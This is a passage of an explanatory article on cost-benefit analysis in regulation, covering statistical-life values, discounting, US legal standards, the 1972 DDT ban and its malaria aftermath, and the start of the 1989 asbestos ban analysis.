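# Weighing a useful technology against its harms: lessons from DDT, asbestos and CFCs for computing

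## What does it mean to weigh a useful product against its harms?

Many useful products also injure people or damage the environment. DDT, an insecticide, protected crops and killed the mosquitoes that carry malaria, but it harmed birds. Asbestos, a mineral fibre that resists heat, made good brake linings and insulation, but breathing in its fibres can cause cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators but destroyed part of the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. All three worked well and cost little, and governments had to decide whether to leave them alone, restrict some uses or ban them. The usual method is cost-benefit analysis, which means adding up the gains and losses of each option, as far as possible in money, and comparing the totals.

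Most products don't need an analysis of benefits and harms, because the buyer weighs the benefit against the price. But the price can leave out harm to people outside the sale. When a workshop cleans metal with a solvent, for example, the vapour may drift into the neighbours' houses and make them ill. Economists call this illness an external harm, a loss to someone who neither buys nor sells the product. Because the solvent's price doesn't include that harm, the workshop uses more than it would if it had to pay for it. The right amount of solvent may still be above zero. According to Van Houtven and Cropper (1996), in *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?*, most economists would have a regulator tighten a standard until the next step costs more than it is worth. Finding that point requires an estimate of how much harm each step prevents.

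### From exposure to deaths avoided

When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assessed asbestos products in the 1980s, its analysts estimated the exposure from each product, meaning how many fibres workers and consumers inhaled because of it. They combined the exposure with the potency of asbestos, which is the likelihood of cancer at a given exposure, to get the risk, or the probability that a person comes to harm. Multiplying the risk by the number of people exposed gives the expected number of cases.

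A tiny risk can matter as much as a large one if enough people share it. In an article for the research institute Resources for the Future, Van Houtven and Cropper reported that the cancer-causing pesticides they studied carried a median lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 1,000 for the people who sprayed them and 1 in 100 million for people who ate the treated food. At those rates, five of every 5,000 people who spray would get cancer on average, as would three of every 300 million who eat the food. None of those three could trace the illness to its source. Harm like this, which is spread over many people, small for each and hard to trace to one cause, is called diffuse harm.

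Analysts count the cases a rule prevents against a baseline, the state of the world without the rule, and choosing that baseline takes judgement. In January 2026 EPA relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides, a group of polluting gases, for certain large and efficient gas turbines. The old limit was 15 parts per million, but ordinary turbines on the market already emitted less than that, so EPA (2026) used 9 parts per million as its baseline. With a baseline of 15, EPA would probably have underestimated the extra pollution from the new rule.

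Users of a restricted product have to switch to a substitute, which has its own costs and dangers. If a solvent kills ten people a year and its replacement kills four, a ban saves six lives a year. In its asbestos analysis, EPA treated every substitute as riskless, an assumption Van Houtven and Cropper considered "of dubious validity". For costs, EPA estimated what buyers and sellers would lose by switching.

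### What a small risk is worth

To compare deaths avoided with dollars spent, analysts use the value of a statistical life, which is the total a group of people would pay for small risk reductions that add up to one expected death avoided. EPA's web page *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives the example of 100,000 people who would pay $100 each, on average, to lower their risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer of them would die that year, and together they would pay $10 million, which is the value of a statistical life for this group. It does not measure what any of them would pay to avoid certain death.

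Most of the evidence comes from wages. Suppose a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year pays $1,000 more than a safe job that needs the same skills. Ten thousand workers in that job would together receive an extra $10 million a year for one expected additional death. Other researchers ask people directly in surveys.

In 1985 an EPA official told a congressional hearing on asbestos that the agency's value of $1 million per life saved was "in essence an arbitrary figure", according to *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (Administrative Conference of the United States, 1988). EPA's current guidelines (2024) recommend $10.7 million in 2022 dollars. Its economists derived that average from 26 estimates, ranging from $1.3 million to $30.2 million, in studies from 1974 to 1991, and they acknowledge that data this old may reflect outdated attitudes to risk and income. The Department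 of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) adjusts for changes in prices and real incomes. The department used $12.5 million for 2022, nearly $2 million more than EPA's figure, and uses $14.2 million for 2025.

Agencies don't have to use the same value for a statistical life. The 2003 edition of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on regulatory analysis, prescribes no single value, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*. It does tell agencies not to vary the value by age. A Federalist Society paper recounts that EPA once did so in part of its analysis of the Clear Skies air-pollution proposal, valuing people over 70 at $2.3 million and younger people at $3.7 million. Older Americans were furious, and EPA dropped the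 "senior discount".

Another difficulty, still unresolved, is that wage studies measure risks that workers take for pay, whereas the solvent workshop's neighbours were not paid for theirs. EPA accepts that people judge a risk differently when they cannot choose or control it, but finds no consensus on how much, or even in which direction, to adjust the figure.

### A solvent with two uses

An invented case shows how the pieces fit together. Small workshops strip paint with a solvent (use A), and a few factories clean precision instruments with it (use B). Banning use A would save 10 lives a year and cost $20 million. Banning use B would save one life a year and cost $60 million, because the factories have no good substitute. They could instead install ventilation for $3 million a year, which would save 0.8 lives a year, or four lives every five years. A statistical life counts for $12 million,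 a round number between the two official ones. The baseline is the present unrestricted use. Two formulas do the work:

net benefit = (lives saved × value of a statistical life) − cost

cost per life saved = cost ÷ lives saved

| Option | Lives saved a year | Cost a year | Net benefit a year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban both uses | 11 | $80 million | +$52 million | $7.3 million |
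| Ban A only | 10 | $20 million | +$100 million | $2.0 million |
| Ban B only | 1 | $60 million | −$48 million | $60 million |
| Ban A, ventilate B | 10.8 | $23 million | +$106.6 million | $2.1 million |

The total ban's benefits exceed its costs, and its cost of $7.3 million per life saved is below the $12 million benchmark. It is still the wrong choice, because the low-cost gains from use A mask a loss on use B. Once the factories have ventilation, also banning use B would save the remaining 0.2 lives a year for another $57 million, or $285 million per life. A regulator who compared the total ban only with doing nothing would adopt it and forgo $54.6 million a year in net benefits.

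Cost per life saved can also mislead. It ranks banning A alone above banning A and ventilating B, even though ventilation is plainly worthwhile at $3.75 million per life. The ratio helps identify bad options, but net benefit is a better guide for choosing among good ones. Both measures depend on how harmful the substitute is. The ban on use A would still be worthwhile if the replacement paint stripper killed eight people a year, but not if it killed nine.

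A positive total also doesn't show who loses. It means the winners gain enough that they could in principle compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but nobody requires them to. EPA's page therefore treats the distribution of gains and losses as a separate question for policymakers.

### Deaths that lie decades away

The table assumes that a ban saves lives at once. Cancer often follows exposure by decades, and analysts give a cost or benefit less weight the further in the future it falls. This is discounting. At a yearly rate r, something t years away has the weight

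1 ÷ (1 + r)^t

One death 30 years from now therefore counts as 0.41 of a death today at a discount rate of 3%, and 0.13 at 7%. Suppose the solvent kills the same number of people, but 30 years after they breathe it. At 3% the ban on use A still passes, with a net benefit of about $29 million, but the total ban no longer passes. At 7% every option in the table fails, including the ban on use A, which has a net cost of about $4 million.

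The US government has changed the discount rates it tells agencies to use. The 2003 edition of Circular A-4 set them at 3% and 7%. A 2023 revision dropped the 7% rate and set 2% for the coming decades, falling to 1.1% for effects in the years 2164 to 2172, as the National Law Review reported. At 2%, a death 30 years away would count 0.55 as much as a death today. The government rescinded the revision in January 2025 (Cordes 2026, *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*). President Trump's order reinstated the 2003 text, and EPA changed the rate in its health-benefits tool to match, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*.

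Critics reject discounting lives altogether. The Center for Effective Government's *OMB Proposes Changes in Regulatory Decision-Making* objects that the practice rests on the idea that a life saved today is worth more than one saved tomorrow. The economist Viscusi answers in *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis* that refusing to discount produces inconsistencies. For example, if analysts discount money but not lives, a programme that saves ten lives for $20 million gets cheaper per life with every year of delay, so the best plan is always to start next year. That is a strong reason to discount lives and money at the same rate, but it doesn't help in choosing between 2%, 3% and 7%.

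### What the law lets a regulator count

Congress has not let EPA weigh benefits against harms in this way under every statute. US environmental statutes follow roughly three standards, which differ in what the agency may consider.

The air-quality provisions of the Clean Air Act contain a risk-only rule, under which an agency judges the danger without regard to cost. EPA must set limits on common pollutants that are "requisite" to protect public health with an "adequate margin of safety". This would be simple if pollution became harmless below some level, but most evidence suggests that fine particles, which come from burning fuel among other sources, have no such level, so any limit above zero leaves some deaths. In 2024 EPA lowered the annual limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre, the level at which its administrator judged the evidence strong enough. EPA still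 published an estimate of costs and benefits, called a regulatory impact analysis, because a presidential order requires one for any major rule. It claimed up to $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent, but could not legally rely on that ratio to set the limit. A federal appeals court kept the limit in June 2026, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule*.

A balancing rule requires an agency to weigh a product's benefits against its risks. The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) lets EPA cancel a pesticide that poses an "unreasonable risk to man or the environment", and requires it to consider economic, social and environmental costs and benefits in deciding what is unreasonable. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), which covers chemicals in commerce, also uses the phrase "unreasonable risk", but Congress changed its meaning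 in that law in 2016.

An instruction to reduce a harm as far as feasible falls between these approaches. The closest environmental example is the Clean Water Act's limits on what factories may discharge. In setting them, EPA considers the cost of the controls to industry but not the value of the cleaner water.

Under a balancing rule, the regulator bans use A of the solvent and requires ventilation for use B. Under a feasibility rule, the outcome for use B depends on whether the factories can pay $60 million a year and stay in business. If they can, they lose the solvent to save one life every five years. A risk-only rule would tend to lead to a ban on both uses, unless the regulator decides that one remaining death every five years is acceptable.

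The risk-only rule rests on an objection to weighing lives against benefits at all. Its defenders argue that a life has no price, and that a neighbour keeps the right to breathe safe air even if the workshop gains more than the neighbour loses. On this view, the value of a statistical life (VSL) turns a moral decision into a technical one. *As the VSL Turns…*, a commentary from the Center for Progressive Reform, makes the same point. The main reply is that regulators put a price on life even when they refuse to name one. A regulator who requires the $3 million ventilation and declines the $60 million ban has valued a life somewhere between the two costs, and economists have worked out such implied prices from EPA's past bans. The reply shows that trade-offs are unavoidable, but not that what people would pay is the right measure of them.

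### EPA stops pricing cleaner air

Since January 2026 EPA has itself left some lives unpriced, though its reason is uncertainty. In the turbine analysis it said it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, and would report only tons of emissions until it trusted its models. Its guidance still includes the value of a statistical life, but cutting those two pollutants had accounted for most of the monetary benefits of many air rules, including rules aimed at other pollutants.

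EPA argues that its single figures gave the public a false sense of precision. It often used one national average value for every ton of pollution, although a ton does more damage near a city than far from one. It also considers the health effects least certain where the air already meets the legal limits. Business groups made a related complaint, reported by the law firm Bracewell (2026), that government gave too much weight to the benefits of cutting fine particles when it set limits on substances such as mercury and lead.

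The turbine rule shows this effect, because EPA reports the savings in dollars and the change in pollution in tons, and a reader cannot subtract one from the other. EPA estimates that the rule will save operators between $33.8 million and $87 million over eight years, at a 3% discount rate. It also estimates that emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help to form fine particles and ozone, will rise by 41 to 88 tons in 2027 and fall by 15 to 296 tons in 2032.

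Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that EPA has published ranges alongside its central estimates for decades, and that scientific review panels repeatedly endorsed its methods. Hubbell once led the EPA team that built its benefits software, so he is defending his own work. But they are right that estimates of what a rule will cost industry are uncertain too, and EPA still publishes those in dollars. For benefits that a rule was not aimed at, they give the example of the 55-mile-an-hour speed limit of 1974, which Congress adopted to save fuel but which also reduced road deaths. An analyst who left out the lives saved would misjudge the law.

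EPA's criticism of national averages is a good argument for finer models or wider ranges, but a poor one for leaving the benefits blank, which works much like counting them as zero in a comparison with dollar costs. *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, a November 2026 Resources for the Future report by Neal Fann, Daniel Mork and Hubbell, estimates that the repeal of federal standards for cars and power plants will cause Americans to forgo about $780 billion in benefits through dirtier air, on top of the climate benefits already lost.

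## How was DDT banned on farms and kept against malaria?

The Swiss chemist Paul Müller discovered in 1939 that DDT kills insects on contact, and he received a Nobel Prize for this in 1948. During the Second World War the Allies used DDT against malaria and against typhus, which lice spread. American farmers and householders could buy it from 1945. It was cheap, killed many kinds of pest, and kept working long after it was sprayed. EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975) puts American use in the 30 years before the ban at about 1.35 billion pounds.

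DDT's greatest benefit was to public health. In 1955 the World Health Organization (WHO) began a campaign to eradicate malaria, relying largely on DDT sprayed inside houses. Malaria disappeared from Europe, North America and much of the Caribbean, and killed far fewer people in India. The campaign left out sub-Saharan Africa, where most malaria deaths now occur. WHO gave up on eradication in 1969.

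American farmers were already giving up DDT before the ban. Annual US purchases fell from about 80 million pounds in 1959 to just under 12 million by the early 1970s, and more than 80% of that was used on cotton. Insects had become resistant, newer pesticides often worked better, and public concern and government restrictions had grown. The baseline for judging the ban is therefore about 12 million pounds a year, and that figure was probably still falling.

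### Birds, mice and the food chain

Farmers liked DDT's persistence, but it was also the main danger. EPA's *DDT* (1975), a review of the ban written for Congress, reported that half the DDT in a soil commonly remains after ten years or more. Some of it evaporates, and some washes into rivers with eroding soil. DDT hardly dissolves in water but dissolves readily in fat, so animals store it. Small fish eat contaminated plankton, larger fish eat the small ones, and ospreys eat the larger fish, so the concentration tends to rise at each step up the food chain.

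The biologist Rachel Carson made this widely known in her book *Silent Spring* (1962). She objected to spraying whole landscapes with chemicals that scientists had barely studied, but she never called for an outright ban on DDT.

The best evidence of harm concerned birds' eggs. Birds that researchers fed DDT, or the compound DDE into which it breaks down, laid eggs with abnormally thin shells. Other researchers found that eggs collected after DDT came into wide use had thinner shells than old eggs in museums. The industry objected that the laboratory doses were unrealistically high and that the link between DDE and thin shells in the wild was only statistical. But the two kinds of evidence support each other, and later work strengthened both. By 1975 scientists knew that DDE blocks the enzyme that pumps calcium in the bird's shell gland, and no other chemical they had tested thinned shells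 as much. As the DDE in ospreys near Long Island declined, the number of young they raised rose from 4 a year to 26.

The cancer evidence was weaker. In a study for the National Cancer Institute, researchers gave 120 compounds to mice, and DDT was one of 11 that caused more tumours. Two European laboratories were also finding liver tumours in mice that ate large amounts of it. Studies of exposed workers had found no link to cancer, but they were too small and too short to detect a cancer that might take decades to appear. Researchers also could not find an unexposed group for comparison, because almost everybody carried some DDT, which is the usual difficulty with a diffuse harm. The evidence has since become somewhat stronger, and in 2015 WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer classed DDT as "probably carcinogenic to humans".

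### The lawsuits that forced a hearing

In October 1969 the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) and other conservation groups petitioned the Department of Agriculture to cancel every registration of DDT and to suspend sales in the meantime. Scientists had helped to found EDF two years earlier to fight DDT in court. At the time, a company could not sell a pesticide across state lines unless the department had registered it. The department moved against some uses, such as those on shade trees and tobacco, but did not respond to the request to suspend sales. In May 1970 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that this silence amounted to a refusal, which EDF could challenge.

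In the decisive ruling, *Environmental Defense Fund v. Ruckelshaus* (January 1971), Judge Bazelon wrote for the court that a "substantial question" about a pesticide's safety obliged the government to issue cancellation notices. The department had conceded such a question in its statement on DDT. A notice started a process in which the manufacturer could ask for a scientific committee and a public hearing, and had to prove that the product was safe. The notice itself didn't take the product off the market. Bazelon added that a pesticide's value against disease should weigh more than its value to a commercial crop.

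The new EPA took over responsibility for pesticides in December 1970. A week after the ruling, its first administrator, William Ruckelshaus, issued notices for all remaining uses of DDT. However, he refused to suspend sales because he saw no imminent hazard. He still refused after a scientific committee, which the industry had requested, advised suspension or a rapid reduction in use.

The hearing ran from August 1971 to March 1972. Thirty-one companies that mixed DDT into finished products defended it, and so did the Department of Agriculture. EPA's pesticide staff and EDF argued for cancellation. The transcript came to 9,312 pages, with testimony from 125 expert witnesses.

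Edmund Sweeney, the hearing examiner, recommended in April 1972 that nearly all the contested uses continue. He found that DDT builds up in food chains and can harm fish and useful animals. But he concluded that it posed no cancer hazard to people, that the contested uses did not harm wildlife, and that its value to farming outweighed its harm. He still thought cotton growers should use less of it as soon as they had effective replacements.

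Defenders of DDT often quote only the favourable half of Sweeney's report. Easter (2020), in *Ruckelshaus, Sweeney and DDT*, an essay openly hostile to them, compares the report with Ruckelshaus's order and shows that Ruckelshaus quoted it at length and disagreed with it, rather than ignoring it as they allege. Sweeney could only recommend, and Ruckelshaus, as administrator, made the decision.

### How Ruckelshaus weighed the evidence

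Ruckelshaus reversed most of Sweeney's recommendations in an opinion dated 2 June 1972 and announced on 14 June, which EPA (1972) published as *Consolidated DDT Hearings*. He applied the old version of the pesticide law, FIFRA, which forbade the sale of any pesticide that, used as directed, would injure people, other vertebrates or useful plants. Read literally, this would have outlawed a great many insecticides, since few kill only the pest. Earlier rulings had therefore interpreted the law as requiring regulators to weigh benefits against risks, and Ruckelshaus followed them. Congress wrote that test, which EPA still applies to pesticides, into the statute with the phrase "unreasonable risk" on 21 October 1972, four months after his order.

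He weighed DDT's risks and benefits by asking whether the country needed it for a given purpose, and how much harm the country could avoid by using something else. He did not do a cost-benefit analysis in money, count lives or put a price on birds. Not all risks, he wrote, "can be translated into dollars and cents", and he said the same of benefits.

He found that cotton growers, who used about 86% of the DDT sold in the United States, could produce enough at a reasonable cost without it. They treated only 38% of the cotton acreage with DDT, and growers in Arkansas and Texas were already doing well with less. He gave little weight to the cost estimates. One unidentified study had put the cost of switching at $15 million, which he wrote had no meaning on its own. Another estimated that growers' variable costs would rise by 5% an acre, but it covered a limited area and left out the subsidies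 that cotton growers received. He had reason to distrust both estimates, but he offered no better ones.

The burden of proof explains much of the difference between Ruckelshaus and Sweeney. Ruckelshaus required EPA's staff to show first that DDT carried a risk, and that a substitute existed if they relied on one. The companies and growers then had to rebut the science, or show that a use was too small to matter or that the substitute would fail or do more harm. EPA therefore did not have to prove that DDT caused cancer in people. Ruckelshaus called that possibility "remote and unquantifiable" and treated it as a reason to demand a clear public benefit. If one chemical caused tumours in the laboratory and another did the same job without them, he would normally choose the second.

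Ruckelshaus found that most of the evidence showed DDE was thinning eggshells. The main witness who disputed this was a graduate student with limited training in statistics, while EDF's witnesses were established bird and wildlife specialists. Sweeney had written that nobody had traced damage to the particular uses he was reviewing. Ruckelshaus thought such tracing was unnecessary, because a chemical that lasts for years and travels far cannot be traced back to one field.

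He wrote that environmental problems "should be parsed with a scalpel, not a hacksaw", and he considered each use separately, much as the regulator in the solvent example should.

| Use of DDT | Substitutes | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton, beans, peanuts, tomatoes, cabbage and other crops | Methyl parathion and related chemicals | Cancelled from 31 December 1972 |
| Green peppers on the Delmarva Peninsula, onions, stored sweet potatoes | None proven for heavy infestations of peppers; none registered for the other two | Cancelled unless growers or sellers asked within 30 days to present more evidence |
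| Mothproofing, and killing bats and mice, by the military | Warfarin for mice, fumigation for bats, other mothproofing | Cancelled |
| Insects that carry disease, quarantine, prescriptions for body lice | Available in most cases | Kept, with a label restricting who may use it |
| Exports | Not considered | Unaffected |

Ruckelshaus let health officials keep DDT even though they usually had an alternative. He compared them to physicians, who need more than one drug, and wanted them to have a reserve in case a substitute failed. Benefit and risk both depended on the scale of use, and a few officials treating an outbreak would release far less DDT than thousands of cotton growers. He set a harder test for crops. Sweeney had recommended keeping every use that the Department of Agriculture considered "essential", but Ruckelshaus pointed out that the parties had agreed only that this was the department's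 opinion.

The small exceptions for vegetables soon ended. EPA cancelled the last farm registrations on 16 April 1973 and refused a new one for stored sweet potatoes, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Cancellation of Last Agricultural Registrations for DDT Use* (1973).

### A more poisonous replacement

The main substitute, methyl parathion, is an organophosphate. These insecticides break down faster than DDT and don't build up in food chains, but they are much more dangerous to the people who spray them. Methyl parathion can poison people who touch, inhale or swallow it. Witnesses at the hearing reported four deaths when tobacco farmers began using it, and attributed almost half of reported pesticide poisonings to organophosphates. In Texas, poisonings had risen significantly after farmers switched.

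The Department of Agriculture argued that the danger of poisoning by methyl parathion favoured keeping DDT. Ruckelshaus answered that careful users could avoid this poisoning, but no instructions on a label could keep DDT out of rivers and birds. He wrote that a farmer should not escape the results of his own carelessness by exposing everyone else to a long-term hazard.

He accepted that many farmers did not yet know how to use the substitute. The country would be better off with organophosphates in the long run, but untrained workers might die in the first months. He therefore delayed the ban to 31 December 1972 to leave time for training before the next growing season. EPA and the Department of Agriculture ran the training as Project Safeguard.

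Ruckelshaus was unusually explicit about the dangers of a substitute, whereas the later asbestos analysis assumed that substitutes were harmless. But he did not estimate how many workers methyl parathion would poison, with or without training. His argument about carelessness also applies better to farmers who spray their own fields than to workers hired to do it. In effect, the ban moved some risk from wildlife and the general public to a much smaller group of farm workers. EPA's 1975 review found no large increase in poisonings after the ban, but the agency admitted that its data were too poor for a firm conclusion.

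### The appeal and the bill for cotton growers

Coahoma Chemical Company and other producers and users challenged the ban in court as too broad, while EDF argued it should have covered health uses too. In December 1973 the appeals court upheld the ban unchanged, with Judge Wilkey writing the opinion in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1973). The judges asked only whether Ruckelshaus had "substantial evidence", meaning enough for a reasonable person to accept his conclusion. They said the same record might also have supported keeping DDT, and they did not decide whether they would have banned it themselves.

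The judges also rejected the complaint that Ruckelshaus had given Sweeney's findings too little weight. They reasoned that the case did not depend on how witnesses behaved while testifying, and that Sweeney, a specialist in coal-mine accidents, had no special expertise in pesticides. The producers objected that little of the evidence came from southeastern cotton fields, but the judges held that general evidence of harm was enough.

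Congress, worried about food and fibre supplies, told EPA to review its decision to ban DDT on farms. EPA's economists compared insecticide spending in 1971 and 1972 with spending in 1973 and 1974. Cotton growers paid $38.3 million a year more in the later period, but the economists attributed only $6.1 million of the rise to the loss of DDT. They added $1.6 million for extra spraying, for a total of about $7.75 million a year after rounding. Estimates at the hearing had been as high as $54 million.

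The ban cost little when averaged over the country, about half a percent of the cost of growing an acre of cotton, or 2.2 cents a year for each consumer. The burden was heavier for around 10,000 farms on the south Atlantic coast, which each paid about $630 more a year while cotton prices were falling. If growers would otherwise have kept using as much DDT as in 1970, the ban cost them roughly 75 cents for each pound they did not spray.

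EPA was reviewing its own decision, which is a reason for caution, and the figure leaves out any harvest losses because the agency had too little data on yields. Still, even several times that cost would have been small beside the recovery of birds across the country. Bald eagles have since recovered enough for the government to take them off the list of threatened species, and the ban was a major cause, along with legal protection. Nobody has put a dollar value on the whole benefit, so the ban's net benefit remains a judgement, one that is fairly easy to make for most of the country but harder for farm workers who handled methyl parathion.

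EPA still allowed DDT in some emergencies. It permitted its use against a weevil that attacks peas in Washington and Idaho, and in 1974 against the tussock moth, which was killing fir trees in the Northwest. In March 1975 it refused Louisiana's request to spray 2.25 million pounds on cotton. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1975), Russell Train, Ruckelshaus's successor, distinguished the cases on the grounds that the weevil programme carried little risk of contamination, the moth threatened severe losses of mature trees, and the 1972 hearing had covered cotton but not the forest use.

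### What the treaty allows

Ruckelshaus deliberately left malaria programmes abroad alone. He repeated an earlier EPA promise not to "regulate the felt necessities of other countries", and the pesticide law did not apply to exports anyway. Montrose, the last American manufacturer, kept making DDT for export until 1982.

A worldwide rule came much later, with the Stockholm Convention, which governments adopted in 2001 and which took effect in 2004. The treaty restricts chemicals that persist in the environment. It ends the use of DDT on crops but lets countries make and use it against insects that carry disease. Those countries must follow WHO's guidelines, use DDT only where they have no safe, effective and affordable local alternative, and report what they use. The parties regularly review whether anyone still needs it. During the negotiations, some environmental groups wanted a fixed date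 for ending all use, but hundreds of malaria specialists signed a letter against it, and the treaty sets no date.

Many malaria mosquitoes rest on an indoor wall after they bite, so a thin coat of DDT on the wall can kill them before they infect someone else. Spraying houses takes much less DDT than spraying cotton did, and little of it reaches rivers. But it exposes the people who live there more, so the later cancer findings count more against spraying houses than against spraying cotton. Malaria is still usually the greater danger to families at risk of catching it.

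In September 2006, about 30 years after it moved away from widespread spraying, WHO announced that indoor spraying should again play a major part in fighting malaria, including in the African countries where transmission is constant. It named DDT among the insecticides programmes could use. In 2009 WHO and the United Nations Environment Programme set out to end the need for DDT by the early 2020s.

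The world used more than 5,000 tonnes of DDT a year in 2001 and less than 4,000 in 2014. India is the only country that still makes it and is the largest user, and on recent counts seven African countries also use it. Mosquito resistance now limits DDT's use more than any law does. In monitoring data that countries reported to WHO for 2010 to 2020, mosquitoes were resistant to DDT's class of insecticides at nearly two-thirds of the sites tested. Some of the mutations responsible also protect mosquitoes against pyrethroids, the newer insecticides used on most bed nets. WHO therefore requires programmes to check for resistance before they spray.

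### Did the ban cost millions of lives?

The dates don't fit a simple version of the claim, made by many defenders of DDT, that the American ban or the movement *Silent Spring* inspired caused millions of malaria deaths. WHO abandoned eradication three years before the American order. American exports of DDT fell from about 70 million pounds in 1970 to 35 million in 1972, before the ban took effect. Malaria deaths stayed high in tropical Africa partly because the parasite became resistant to the standard drugs, and the eradication campaign had never covered that region.

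Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, is the most cited example. Spraying cut malaria there from nearly three million cases a year in the mid-1940s to 17 in 1963. The government then stopped spraying, and by 1969 the country had more than half a million cases. This is good evidence that DDT had worked and that stopping was a disaster. But the government stopped eight years before Ruckelshaus signed his order, because malaria had almost vanished and the eradication plan called for spraying to end at that stage. When the epidemic came, Sri Lanka resumed using DDT, but its main malaria mosquito had become resistant, so the country switched to another insecticide, malathion, in the 1970s. WHO declared the country free of malaria in 2016.

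KwaZulu-Natal, a province of South Africa, provides stronger evidence for DDT. In 1996 the province's malaria programme replaced DDT with pyrethroids, which leave no stains on the walls. *Anopheles funestus*, a mosquito that decades of DDT spraying had driven out, then returned, and it could survive pyrethroids. South Africa's recorded malaria cases rose from fewer than 10,000 in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2000, most of them in KwaZulu-Natal. The province went back to DDT in 2000, and its cases fell from about 42,000 that year to under 10,000 in 2001.

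Nobody can credit DDT with the whole fall in malaria, because the province also introduced a better drug in early 2001, and a new spraying programme with a different insecticide had begun across the border in Mozambique. Still, the case shows the harm a failed substitute can do, and it supports Ruckelshaus's decision to keep DDT in reserve for health officials. The death toll was far from millions, as South Africa recorded fewer than 500 malaria deaths in 2000. No treaty or foreign law had forced the switch away from DDT, and South Africa could reverse it within a few years because it could still buy DDT and pay for its own spraying.

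The critics have a stronger case about poorer countries, which may not have had that choice. Even where the law exempts malaria control from a ban, a programme can lose DDT if donors won't pay for it or manufacturers stop making it. Mozambique relied on foreign donors for most of its health budget, and its officials said in 2000 that those donors would not accept DDT. In Uganda, exporters feared that European buyers would reject crops with traces of it. Each farm ban also shrank the market, and one manufacturer after another closed.

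Donor pressure against DDT, where it occurred, does not show how many people died as a result. To estimate the deaths, an analyst would have to know how many houses a country would otherwise have sprayed, whether its mosquitoes were still susceptible to DDT, and what it did with the money instead. Many programmes turned to bed nets, which also save lives. Spraying requires trained teams to return to every house once or twice a year, which many governments could not manage even with DDT in stock. Donor reluctance probably led to deaths in some places, but the evidence does not support a figure in the millions, and it gives even less support for attributing that many deaths to the 1972 order.

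Some opponents of DDT make the opposite claim, which is no better supported. Easter argues that heavy spraying of crops, especially cotton, bred resistant mosquitoes, and that Ruckelshaus may have saved millions of lives by ending it. Farms did use far more DDT than malaria programmes, and much of the resistance came from that use. But his order stopped the spraying only on American farms, and the United States had already eliminated malaria. Any lives it saved elsewhere depended on other governments following the example, and Easter doesn't estimate how many governments did so because of it.

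## Why did the US asbestos ban fail in 1991, and why does a narrower one stand?

Ruckelshaus ended most uses of DDT without assigning dollar values to its benefits or harms, and the courts upheld him. In 1989 EPA banned most asbestos products on a record of more than 45,000 pages, with estimates of the cost and the deaths avoided for each product, but an appeals court threw the ban out. The scientific case against asbestos was much stronger than the case against DDT, so the different outcomes must be due to the law and EPA's calculations.

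Manufacturers put asbestos into insulation, brake linings, roofing, floor tiles, gaskets and fireproof clothing. Water companies liked asbestos-cement pipe because it was strong and did not corrode. Breathing in the fibres can cause asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, as well as lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs and other organs. Disease usually appears 10 to 40 years after exposure. Rothschild (2023), in *Unreasonable Risk*, a legal history drawn largely from EPA's archives, reports that scientists in the mid-1980s blamed asbestos for between 3,300 and 12,000 cancers a year in the United States, nearly all of them fatal. Another 65,000 people were living with asbestosis.

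Most of those illnesses came from long-past exposure, which no ban could undo. American asbestos consumption had peaked in 1973 and was below a third of that level by the early 1980s. As with DDT, a ban would mainly speed up a decline that had already begun.

### Ten years to a three-stage ban

EPA chose asbestos as the test case for its new power under TSCA to restrict chemicals already on sale. It announced its plans in 1979 but did not issue a final rule until July 1989. Rothschild attributes most of the delay to the White House budget office. After lobbying by the asbestos industry, that office pressed EPA to leave asbestos to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces. OSHA tightened its exposure limit in 1986, relying heavily on respirators, and so reduced the number of deaths that EPA could expect a ban to prevent.

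Under EPA's *Asbestos* (1989), the final rule, companies had to stop making and importing asbestos products in three stages:

- by August 1990, roofing felt, flooring felt, floor tiles, cement sheet, pipeline wrap and clothing
- by August 1993, most gaskets, clutch facings, and brakes for new vehicles
- by August 1996, pipe, shingles, paper, roof coatings and replacement brakes

Sellers had another year or two to clear their stock, and companies could apply for exemptions. EPA left several uses out of the ban because it knew of no affordable substitute, such as rocket engines and battery separators. It also allowed asbestos diaphragms in chlorine plants.

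EPA estimated that the ban would prevent 202 deaths, or 148 after discounting at 3% a year. It would cost $450 million to $800 million, depending on the price of substitutes, which is roughly $3 million to $5.4 million for each discounted death prevented. EPA refused to put a dollar value on a life in this rule, but its 1983 guidelines gave a range of $400,000 to $7 million in 1982 dollars, with an average of $3.7 million. The ban as a whole looked defensible by that standard.

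It looked much less so product by product. EPA had weighed asbestos products separately, and Van Houtven and Cropper later studied 39 of these decisions statistically. The table uses figures from *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), in which the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, overturned the ban. The court gave no separate cost for brakes, so that entry is roughly EPA's total minus the other rows, and the true cost may have been lower.

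| Product | Deaths avoided over 13 years | Cost | Cost per death avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes and other friction products | More than 102 | At most about $40–90 million | Under $1 million |
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
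| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |

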